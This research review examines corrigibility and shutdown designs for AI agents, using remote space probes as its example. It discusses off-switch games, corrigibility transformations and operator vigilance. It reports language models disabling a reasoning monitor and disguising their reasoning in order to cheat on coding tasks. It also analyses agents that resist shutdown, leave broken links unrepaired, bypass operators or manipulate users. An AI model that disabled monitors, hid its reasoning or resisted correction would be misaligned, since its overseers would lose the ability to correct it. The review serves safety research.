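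A remote system may also never receive the request. If its receiver is dead, an agent that would rather continue can gain as much by doing nothing as it could by blocking the button. It can infer from silence that the link may be broken, but not that anyone objects to what it is doing. Thorstad's point about caring what people want could still help, but only if the agent wants to find out what they would say and will spend resources repairing the link to do so.

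### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness. A *trajectory* is everything that happens up to the moment of shutdown, and his agents would have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent prefers five facts to four in a ten-day trajectory. It has no preference between a ten-day trajectory and a twenty-day one, even if somebody adds a fact to one of them. An agent that regarded the two as exactly equal would prefer whichever one gained the extra fact.

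In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to behave this way in a *gridworld*, a small game on a board of squares. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to neural networks and many more boards. In one of their examples, the agent has two moves before shutdown and can reach a coin worth 2. If it first steps on a button that delays shutdown by one move, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. An agent that behaves as intended presses the button half the time and takes the best coin it can reach whether or not it presses the button.

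To train this, the researchers have an agent play the same board 32 times without remembering its earlier choices. The reward for a coin of value $c$ is

$$r = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where $i$ is the number of the current run, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length. They set $\lambda$ to 0.9. If the agent has chosen the long run twice and does so a third time, the multiplier is 0.9. If it switches to the short run, the multiplier is about 1.11. Because it can't remember what it chose before, the best it can do is choose at random.

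On 200 test boards with layouts they had not seen in training, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for how randomly they chose between lengths. They also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinary agents, by 11% or 18% depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues did not expect this larger share, and suspect that the randomness kept the agents from memorising the training boards.

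The newer *Towards shutdownable agents* includes a harder test on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models could make a later shutdown more likely, but only by accepting a lower score at every run length. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. In an earlier version of the experiment, where a model could influence a human overseer to postpone shutdown, the rate fell from 91% to 47%. The training clearly carries over to new situations, but a rate of 47% is far from safe. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every run length.

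Thorstad objects that the method gains safety by sacrificing performance. On the board with the two coins, an ordinary agent always collects 4, while the intended agent averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, those figures would be 100 and 51. He notes that the number of coins lost has no limit. As a share of what the ordinary agent collects, the loss stays below half with two possible run lengths but could approach nine tenths with ten. Cullen and colleagues agree that expected coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They do not use that measure because an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and such agents are liable to resist shutdown.

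How much this matters depends on what counts as shutdown. If a probe learned to treat a collision as another form of shutdown, it would spend no fuel avoiding one. There is also a problem with corrections that do not change how long the agent runs, of which there are many. When operators give a probe a new objective and leave it switched on, it may run for the same length of time whether it adopts the new objective or keeps the old one. The probe is then free to prefer keeping the old one, unless its designers treat every change of objective as a shutdown followed by a replacement.

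### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

A different approach takes almost any goal and rewrites it so that the agent accepts changes. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper that first appeared in 2025 and that he revised in August 2026, calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels. The construction works like this:

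1. The agent gets a free way to refuse updates. Each action now comes in two versions, one that refuses any update sent while the agent carries it out and one that accepts.
2. The agent becomes *myopic*, which means that it cares only about the reward for its present action. That reward is a prediction of how well the original goal would do in the long run after this action, so the agent still acts with foresight.
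3. The prediction always assumes that the agent refuses updates, even when it has chosen the version that accepts them.
4. Accepting earns a small bonus, $\delta$.

The new reward for an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is

$$R_C = Q_G(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accepts}]$$

where $Q_G$ is the predicted long-run value under the original goal, and the bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. Hudson's example is an agent that has to cross a tile where a shutdown request may reach it. It can take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. With made-up values, a 90% chance of a request and a bonus of 1, the choices look like this:

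| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Go straight there, accept | 2 | 21 |
| Press the blocking button first, refuse | 18 | 18 |
| Press the blocking button first, accept | 18 | 19 |

Letting the agent refuse without penalty removes its reason to take the detour. An agent that had to accept every request would compare 2 with 18 in the original column and take the detour. Because the reward assumes refusal whatever the agent does, the small bonus is enough to make accepting the best choice. The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise that reward by using the action to tamper with its goal.

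In Hudson's gridworld version of this example, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of 64 training runs, depending on the set-up. This was about the maximum possible, because the tile sent a request only 90% of the time. No other design exceeded 10%. Agents hard-coded to accept shutdown learned to press the blocking button in 62.5% and 80% of runs. In a second game, picking certain supervised fruit triggered a change of goal. Hard-coded agents mostly learned to avoid that fruit, whereas the transformed agents picked it and accepted at least 95% of the updates.

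The language-model experiment is weaker evidence. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop them if it found an intention to cheat. When they could switch off the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%, but that prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so most of the drop may simply be obedience. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17% to 0.1%, even though every version of the prompt told the models that disguise could help them avoid detection. This drop may be obedience too, because a model following an instruction to think as though the monitor will be off has no reason to disguise its reasoning. Hudson thinks that building the goal into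 training would probably make it more robust, but has not yet tested this on language models.

Hudson attaches a condition to the theory that matters a great deal when operators are far away. Letting an agent refuse updates without penalty discourages it from blocking them in other ways only if those ways would leave it worse off. Otherwise, the transformed goal gives it no reason not to block them. Hudson therefore wants disrupting the update channel to leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

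Designers can set up a button so that the agent would have to go out of its way to press it. When a communication link fails by itself, however, leaving it broken takes no effort, while repairing it takes time. The transformed agent sees no value in a working receiver because it evaluates the repair as though it would refuse any message that came through. It also earns its bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one can reach it. The agent therefore has no reason to restore the link, even though it would accept any correction that arrived.

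### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

Instead of rewriting a single goal, Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five and ranks them:

1. Deference: propose an action and wait for a person to approve it or switch the agent off.
2. Switch access: leave the off switch as reachable as it would have been if the agent had done nothing.
3. Truthfulness: send only true messages.
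4. Caution: avoid steps that change what is possible later.
5. The ordinary task.

Each has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for violating a higher-weighted one. If task scores run from −1 to 1 and any incautious step loses at least half a point, weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 would meet his conditions. The agent would then score +10 for waiting and −10 for acting alone, but at most 1 for the task.

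In one version of the off-switch game, the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. Nayebi proves that in a single round of this game, the agent's best policy is to wait, leave the switch as it is, tell the truth and avoid irreversible steps. The proof holds even if the agent does not know what people value. A separate result, that people are no worse off on average, assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever continuing has the lower expected value. A distant operator with old telemetry will often be unable to do that.

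The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It requires the safety margins between the weights to exceed a quantity that depends on $\gamma$, the weight that the agent puts on the next round relative to the present one. The margin for caution is always smaller than its own weight, $\alpha_4$. The quantity it has to exceed is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the combined weights, which come to more than $4\alpha_4$. This means that

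$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha_4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}$$

So the theorem applies only to an agent that values the next round at less than a ninth of the present one. For such an agent, the bound on the chance of a violation grows more than ninefold with each round. Over ten rounds, it multiplies the errors in learning and planning by more than 400 million. The actual failure rate could be far lower, but the theorem offers little assurance for a long mission unless those errors are almost zero.

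Nayebi proves that if an attacker has altered the agent, no general method can decide whether it will ever misbehave, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. He presented the framework as implementable in the 2025 version of the paper, but wrote in the version published in February 2026 that it is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

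All of these designs combine corrigibility with a task, and conflict between the two causes some of the difficulty. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. His plan, *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, is to train an agent that wants only to keep its *principal*, the person it answers to, able to understand it, correct its flaws and control what it does. The agent would still do useful work, because carrying out instructions is part of leaving the principal in charge. It would have no reason to give up corrigibility, because it would have no second goal to protect.

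This agent would repair the antenna because it thinks it may be flawed and wants people to be able to fix it. It would treat a broken receiver as an emergency, while the survey would matter to it only because its principal asked for it.

Critics doubt that anyone can specify or train such a goal. Harms has tried to define it mathematically, roughly in terms of how much the principal's values affect what happens, but he calls the result "faux" in his title, "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, has long argued that deferring to correction conflicts with how capable goal-directed systems reason, so training would tend to produce something else. Complete success would also give enormous power to the principal, whoever that was.

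Supporters answer that a nearly corrigible agent might be good enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that corrigibility is a "broad basin". In his view, a mostly corrigible agent will help people find and fix its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible over time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) weighs this claim against the opposite worry, that training might produce agents that resist changes to their goals, and finds no result that settles the question.

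The basin argument is weakest for the most distant systems. It relies on people repeatedly finding and correcting faults, but operators on Earth could complete only about eleven exchanges a century with a probe at Proxima Centauri. If Christiano is right, developers should do as much of that correction as possible before launch.

### Whether successors stay correctable

An agent that accepts correction is of limited use if it builds others that don't. Same-length preferences don't rule this out. In a reply under *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers conceded that such an agent would create sub-agents if that helped at every possible length of run, but gave two reasons for optimism. Exact copies inherit the original's preferences, whereas an agent that wanted sub-agents with different preferences would have to train them and would face its own problem of controlling them. And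 because the agent would spend no resources to avoid an early shutdown, it would spend none to hide what it was doing, so people could notice and step in. The point about copies holds anywhere, but the one about noticing assumes that somebody is watching, which may not be true for years at a time on a distant probe.

Hudson extends his transformation to successors. The agent can refuse updates to its successors as well as to itself, which removes the advantage of building one that nobody can update. It also incurs a penalty larger than any possible gain for creating an agent whose goal is not corrigible in the same way. Hudson assumes that designers know which actions create such agents, and suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on a non-corrigible goal. That might miss a probe that assembles a helper from existing software.

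Nayebi would copy the five objectives word for word into every new agent. This is simple, but a more advanced successor might interpret the same words differently, as with any goal copied without error.

### Who repairs the antenna

The jammed antenna is a useful common test. The link is silent, so nobody on Earth can ask for the repair, and making it would lose 5 of the survey's 100 points. A designer might also add a reward to the task for keeping a working receiver, and the last column shows whether that would help.

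| Design | Does it free the antenna? | Would a payment for a working receiver change that? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal | No, and it gains by staying out of reach | Only above 27.5 points |
| Utility indifference | No, the delay costs 5 points and contact is worth nothing | Yes, above 5 points |
| Same-length preferences | No, it will not pay to make an earlier shutdown more likely | Yes, if the repair then raises its score at every length |
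| Hudson's transformation | No, it plans as if it would refuse every update | Yes, above 5 points |
| Nayebi's ranked objectives | No, it waits for approval that cannot arrive | No, the task ranks too low |
| Corrigibility as the only goal | Yes, before it resumes the survey | It already does |

Nayebi's agent does worst here, surprisingly for a design that ranks access to the switch second. He compares access with what it would have been had the agent done nothing, and penalises increases as well as decreases so that the agent does not start pressing the switch itself or adding ways to reach it. If the switch is already out of reach, doing nothing keeps it there and brings no penalty. A repair would raise access from 0 to 1 and lose 8 points with the weights above. Acting without approval would also turn +10 into −10, so the repair scores at least 28 points less than waiting. The agent is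 harmless in this state, as it would be if a lease lapsed, but it would stay there until something else restored the link.

An agent's designer could probably give it a reason to restore lost access by comparing the operators' current access to the off switch with their access at launch. A jammed antenna would then count against the agent until the antenna worked again, and operators could approve the repair before launch. The agent might also undo a change that operators had made on purpose, such as retiring an old receiver, so they would need a way to update the comparison.

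Harms's agent passes easily, but if its only goal is to keep people in charge, it might keep adding antennas, because each one helps, and never resume the survey. Harms would presumably answer that a corrigible agent avoids large steps that nobody has asked for. That is reasonable to expect of a successfully trained agent, but nobody yet has a definition precise enough to test it against.

Rewarding an agent for keeping a working receiver is the easiest remedy, and it works for three quite different designs. It makes contact part of the agent's job, much as JPL requires a commandable state on every mission. It is hard to define "working" so that the agent cannot earn the reward with a broken receiver. One way is to reward the agent only when it receives a fresh code, signed on Earth, which it could not have invented. But if Earth then sends nothing for a week, the agent loses reward even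 though its antenna works, and has a reason to start taking the antenna apart. A similar problem occurred on Voyager 2 in 1978, when a timer switched the spacecraft away from a working receiver.

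## Whether an agent should wait for operators when waiting is costly

Unlike the probe with the jammed antenna, an agent with a working link can ask for permission, so it has to decide whether the answer is worth waiting for. A rover that sought approval before every metre would never do anything its operators disliked, but it would cover very little ground.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, set out the small model from which most formal work on this choice starts. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot only has a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three choices:

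1. It acts at once and bypasses the human, which is worth $U$.
2. It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It tells the human what it proposes and waits. The human then either lets it go ahead, for $U$, or switches it off, for 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility. A rational human allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so the robot that waits gets the good cases and avoids the bad ones. Compared with the better of its other two choices, it gains

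$$\Delta = \min\{\,P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0]\,\}$$

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off. The second is the harm it would risk by acting alone. Without the human, the robot would pick whichever mistake is smaller on average, and letting the human decide avoids that mistake. $\Delta$ is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its choice gains a little by asking.

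The gain from waiting comes entirely from what the human knows. If the robot treated the off switch as a random event, waiting could never beat the better of its other choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this matches earlier work by Soares and colleagues, in which the best result was an agent with no preference about whether it was switched off.

People make mistakes, of course. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, with a number $\beta$ for how erratic the choices are. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when the robot should still wait. If its belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, waiting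 is best as long as

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

A robot that is twice as uncertain will therefore tolerate a human who is four times as erratic, while a nearly certain robot will tolerate almost no error.

### When the agent is wrong about what people want

The guarantee also needs the robot's beliefs to be sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looked at what happens when programmers get them wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns what a person wants from the person's behaviour.)

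In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the risky action at either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain which value applies and treats the human's advice as evidence, but both values are higher than 1, so no advice can change its choice. Faulty systems therefore lose 50 points in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. The remaining games cannot make up for this because none is worth more than 2. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, since the faulty system ignores that as well.

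Hard-coding the system to obey the instruction helps, giving the human an expected 0.9 points per game. It stops working if the system can take a route on which nobody can give the instruction, because the faulty system then takes that route. Carey also tried rewarding the system for shutting down, but a large reward made the sound systems shut down too. Utility indifference, the exact compensation that Armstrong proposed, worked if avoiding the instruction had some disadvantage for the system, and failed if avoiding it brought even a trivial benefit.

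A system cannot always find its own error by checking whether its model predicts what people do. Carey describes a system that cannot tell a better action from a worse one. It counts every human choice of the better action as a successful prediction, so it passes the check and keeps choosing the worse action.

Carey's result is a serious objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because people want an off switch mainly in case the programmers have made this kind of mistake.

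### The price of an answer

Even a sound agent may have good reason not to wait. Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

$$\text{act alone: } 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4 \qquad\qquad \text{free, correct human decision: } 0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

Waiting is better only while the loss from delay is less than 4, which is also the value of $\Delta$ here. If each hour of delay adds 0.5 to the loss, the agent should wait up to 8 hours. The table applies this rule to real distances, assuming that operators answer instantly.

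| Where the agent is | Shortest wait | Cost of the wait | Value of waiting | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, at its farthest | 44 minutes | 0.37 | 7.63 | 4 |
| Neptune | 8 hours 20 minutes | 4.17 | 3.83 | 4 |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 48 hours | 24 | −16 | 4 |

The answer may also never come. If it arrives with probability $q$, the agent does nothing when it hears nothing, and the wait costs $c$, then waiting is better only when

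$$8q - c > 4$$

$q$ must exceed one half if using the link carries no penalty, and three quarters after a four-hour wait. An agent that treated silence as permission would score higher on this measure, but anyone able to jam the link could then remove the operators' veto.

Operators' mistakes further reduce the value of waiting. If operators give the wrong answer with probability $e$, regardless of the stakes, a decision from them without delay is worth $8 - 12e$. The longest worthwhile wait falls from 8 hours to 5 hours 36 minutes at an error rate of one in ten, and to zero at one in three.

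These results depend heavily on the size of the possible loss. Suppose the agent risks a loss of 20,000 with probability 0.002 and otherwise gains 10. Acting alone now has an expected value of about −30, so the agent's best alternative to waiting is to do nothing. It should wait up to 20 hours for the operators and abandon the action if they haven't responded by then. Losses from delay justify acting alone only if acting alone has a positive expected value.

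*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that an agent that is sure of what people want never asks a human if asking carries any penalty. Without a penalty, it has no reason to avoid asking a rational human. In 1,000 simulations with no penalty but a human who sometimes erred, an agent that relied on a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while agents that tracked their uncertainty often did. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise messages. A company can follow that advice for an office assistant, but it cannot remove the delay in sending signals to Neptune.

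### Asking more than once

The original game also ends after one decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that its main results hold only if human feedback is free, and that repeated play may give an agent new reasons to avoid shutdown.

Suppose a probe has 100 surveys to make and knows two methods. It proposes the first, and its operators, who know that this method does damage, tell it to shut down. The probe learns that the first method is bad but nothing about the second. If the second method might be good, a probe that maximises its operators' utility will skip a turn, stay on and propose the second method. It avoids the damage but disobeys the shutdown order.

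Operators can remove this incentive by adding a third possible answer, "not that, suggest something else". If they order a shutdown when they could have sent that answer, the probe can conclude that they see no use in anything else it might do. The extra answer needs only about one more bit of uplink.

When an agent needs repeated approvals, operators must also choose between many small ones and a few large ones. Take ten actions like the one above. If operators judge each action separately and err 2% of the time, each decision is worth 7.76 before the cost of the exchange. If they approve all ten as a single plan, they need only one exchange but probably judge less well. With an error rate of 20% per action, the plan is worth 56 before that cost. Separate approvals are better if an exchange costs less than 2.4, or 4 hours 48 minutes at the earlier rate. If exchanges take longer than that,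 operators should approve plans, even though they will make more mistakes.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, include the cost of asking in a multi-step game. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the agent has asked. In a small grid world with lava, the human did not know the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided immediate danger. The agent still learned to ask near the lava and act elsewhere, and it reached its goal without a safety violation. Overman and Bayati also reduced violations on office-style tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, by training two 30-billion-parameter language models, one for each role.

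Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by asking less often at some step, the human cannot lose by it. The proof requires that asking burdens the agent and that the payoffs tie the agent's and the human's interests together. They treat these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. Carey's sign error is a case where the designer wrongly believes that the interests are tied together.

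### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters, which is rarely true of remote operators. Garber and colleagues therefore let the human and the agent each see only part of the situation, while both still want the same outcome.

Their main example is a request to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

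| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so the human agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The best joint policy is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. A human who receives a request then knows the code is modern and allows it only on version 2.0. The four outcomes are +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4. A perfectly rational human and a perfectly helpful AI therefore do better when the AI sometimes bypasses the human.

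Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can make every decision without loss, even if it does not know the whole situation. When each side knows something relevant that the other does not, better-informed operators can end up with fewer decisions to make. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks a human who sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When the human sees the full number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI runs one type of code without asking.

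A request for approval can inform the human only if she treats the request itself as information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The retrieval is worth −840 to the operator if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the retrieval looks worth +49 to her and she would approve it. Asking her reduces the payoff by 100. The robot expects her to approve anyway, so it retrieves the item without asking, and the stack falls.

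If both sides had agreed that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it as soon as the request arrived. On average the agreement is worth 96 points per retrieval, even though the robot is only 50% sure that she has these preferences. The request needs only one bit, which makes the idea attractive for slow links. The agreement also gives designers a reason to keep requests rare, because a request carries no information if the agent asks about everything.

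Without an agreement, the operator might learn from repeated accidents that the robot's retrievals are dangerous. The robot could also send early requests that it expects her to ignore, so that she takes later ones seriously. Tong shows that this can be worthwhile if the harm is large enough, but the first request costs 100 and prevents no harm.

### How the width of the channel changes deference

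Garber and colleagues also let the two sides exchange messages before they act. If the AI can send everything it sees, the human can make every decision, so the AI can always defer. The AI never needs to defer if the human can send it everything she knows. In the file game, a one-bit message in either direction is enough to raise the average payoff to 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can defer less when it is able to tell its operators more, and that a single additional message can take it from always waiting to almost never waiting. A small made-up case shows how deference can fall. A probe finds one of three kinds of ground and can drill or leave it alone. Its operators know which of three follow-up missions has received funding, which affects what a sample is worth. All nine combinations of ground and mission are equally likely.

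| | Ground A | Ground B | Ground C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mission funded | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Second mission funded | −6 | +10 | +4 |
| Neither funded | −4 | −4 | −3 |

| What the probe can send | Best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A bare request | Always ask | 16/9 |
| A request with one of two labels | Ask about A and B, drill C without asking | 25/9 |
| A request with one of three labels | Always ask | 28/9 |

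With two labels, the probe does best by using one for A and the other for B, where a wrong decision loses the most points. It has no label left for C, so it drills there without asking and loses 3 points if neither mission has funding. If it asked every time, it would average 24/9. So if operators widened the channel from no labels to two, the probe would ask less often, and they would have to widen it again before it always asked.

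A spacecraft's downlink, which carries the AI's messages, is often much faster than the uplink that carries the operators' messages, as it was in Cassini's improved safe mode. Whether such a link favours deference depends on whether each channel can carry everything its sender knows, not on which channel is faster. The news about funding fits into a few bits, while a day of camera images may overwhelm a downlink thousands of times faster than the uplink. A slow uplink can therefore give the agent everything it needs to decide alone, even when a fast downlink can't keep the operators fully informed.

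Designers who want people to decide should reserve the downlink for facts that could change the decision. They should also be careful with the result that a fully informed AI never needs to defer, because it concerns a payoff that the AI and its operators share, and an AI with Carey's sign error would not share it. Operators therefore still need to be able to stop the agent, however much information they send it.

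Garber and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a single round, free feedback, a common payoff and a rational human, and they leave open how often their odd cases occur in practice. They relax one assumption by studying a human who infers nothing from the fact that the AI asked. The odd effects remain, and giving this human more information can even lower the payoff. The results are more useful as a warning against simple rules of thumb about bandwidth than as a prediction of how a particular probe will behave.

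### Several agents with one operator

Agrawal and colleagues show that agents in a fleet may not wait for operators, even if each would wait when acting alone. In their example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, and each knows that the manager sometimes makes mistakes.

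If the other campaign is certain not to run, each agent prefers to wait, since it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. When both campaigns are possible, an agent that waits risks the operators deciding to run only the other one. It can prevent that by launching first. If neither agent chooses at random, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking. They then expect −0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited.

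The problem disappears if the value of two actions together is simply the sum of their separate values. Agents that would each wait when alone then also wait in a group of any size. But even a small bonus for acting together can change this. Suppose an agent waits only while it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, and it expects 0.4. If acting alongside another agent adds 0.15, the expected value rises to 0.55 when the agent expects the other to act, so it no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for many other ways of combining values.

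Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, also found that one agent in an earlier two-agent model sometimes became, oddly, more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational. This happened when the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted.

Agents that could communicate might agree to wait, but those in the advertising example choose at the same moment and cannot talk to each other. Satellites that are out of contact with each other fit the model more closely. Their operators could give each satellite its own power budget and targets, which would bring the values closer to a simple sum.

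### A calculation or a rule

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want deference to follow from the agent's own reasoning. An agent that understands why it defers can treat an engineer's order differently from a toddler's, and its designers do not have to foresee every case.

Critics reply that an uncertain agent's reason to defer can run out. Once it has learned all it can from people, it gains nothing more by asking them. This is the problem of "fully updated deference", which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes as the reply of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research centre that Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley. If the agent has learned people's wishes correctly, the loss of deference may do little harm. But $\Delta$ measures only the harm that the agent believes possible, so as the agent grows more confident, the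 longest wait it will accept shrinks towards zero, whether or not its confidence is justified. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents with settled goals are normal in practice, but grants that others disagree.

The alternative is a rule that holds whatever the agent calculates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives shutdown commands strict priority over every other task, much as Nayebi's ranked objectives do, and reserves uncertainty for everything else. Carey would put the rule in a small module of verified code that can override the rest of the system, and give the agent a slight incentive to keep the module. Thorstad defines the requirement only for specified circumstances, because people may want the agent to behave differently in others.

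Designers can resolve part of this dispute by separating obeying an order from waiting for one. A rule to obey every authentic stop order loses nothing until an order arrives, whereas a rule to wait for approval would lose 24 points per decision at Voyager 1's distance, for an action worth 4 points. Even people who distrust the agent's calculations cannot require approval for everything. They can require it for a list of irreversible actions that the mission could do without, and let the agent work out when to ask about the rest.

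The main disagreement is about orders that arrive late. A stop order that reaches a probe near Neptune is based on pictures more than eight hours old, and the probe may have learned since then that stopping will wreck it. Garber and colleagues' result supports letting the better-informed party decide, which here may well be the probe. But a probe with a sign error would be just as confident, and its operators could not tell from a refusal whether the probe was sound or faulty. People who think such errors are rare will want the probe to use its judgement, while those who expect undetected errors will accept occasionally losing a sound probe so that a faulty one stops when told to.

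## What operators can learn from limited and delayed reports

A system that obeys every authentic stop order can still do damage indefinitely if nobody sees a reason to send one. Operators have to notice a problem before they can correct it, and with a remote system, noticing is often the slowest step.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, build noticing into their definition of a controllable agent. Let $U$ be the value of the outcome to the human and $U_{S=0}$ its value if the agent shuts down. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

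1. **Obedience.** Whenever the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down, together with any sub-agents it has created.
2. **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever stopping is better on average than continuing, given what she has seen: $E[U \mid \text{seen}] < E[U_{S=0} \mid \text{seen}]$.
3. **Caution.** Stopping does no harm on average: $E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.

Without caution, an agent could keep its human well informed and obey her perfectly, yet make itself so indispensable that she never dares to switch it off.

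Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent does no harm on average. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop and the obedient agent complies, so the average outcome is at least as good as if the agent had always stopped. Because the agent is cautious, the average outcome of always stopping is zero or above. They also prove that an obedient agent that ensures vigilance leaves people no worse off than shutdown would, even if people change their minds about what they want, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

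The guarantee is weaker than it sounds for an operator with poor telemetry, because vigilance depends on what she has seen, which may be very little. The action from the previous section is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. An operator who sees nothing expects +4 from it, so she counts as vigilant even if she never stops the agent. The theorem holds because +4 is above zero, but an operator who could see which case she was in would expect +8, since she would stop the agent in the bad case.

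The operator's estimates also have to be right. If the chance of the bad outcome is really one half, the action is worth −5 on average, and an operator who still values it at +4 is not vigilant. Nor is an operator who believes "all is well" from an agent that sends that message whether or not it is true.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. They compare it with *shutdown alignment*, in which the agent stops whenever it ought to, with or without a request. That would suit a distant probe, but operators would give up a good deal of control. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what she really wants and does the opposite of what she tells it, yet it counts as shutdown aligned because it stops whenever it should. Vigilance and caution also refer to what people truly value, so designers can't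 check either condition exactly without already knowing those values, and correction is supposed to supply that knowledge.

An operator with old or limited information can remain vigilant by stopping the agent whenever she is in doubt, but she will make more unnecessary stops than she would with better reports.

### What each kind of report leaves out

Operators usually monitor spacecraft through periodic telemetry. NASA's TIMED satellite was designed to be run by eight people on a single shift, who checked its status once a day (Harvey, 2003, *The TIMED Autonomy System*). Each onboard processor switches a value in the telemetry back and forth as a heartbeat, and if the value freezes, other software starts a recovery. The satellite also records the commands it has carried out. When it passes over a ground station at night, software on Earth compares the telemetry with a list of known faults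 and pages a team member if it finds one.

A heartbeat proves that a program is running, but a running program can still produce wrong answers. The list on the ground contains only faults that somebody anticipated. A fault that begins just after a daily contact goes unseen for almost 24 hours, so TIMED's designers gave the spacecraft more onboard protection than usual.

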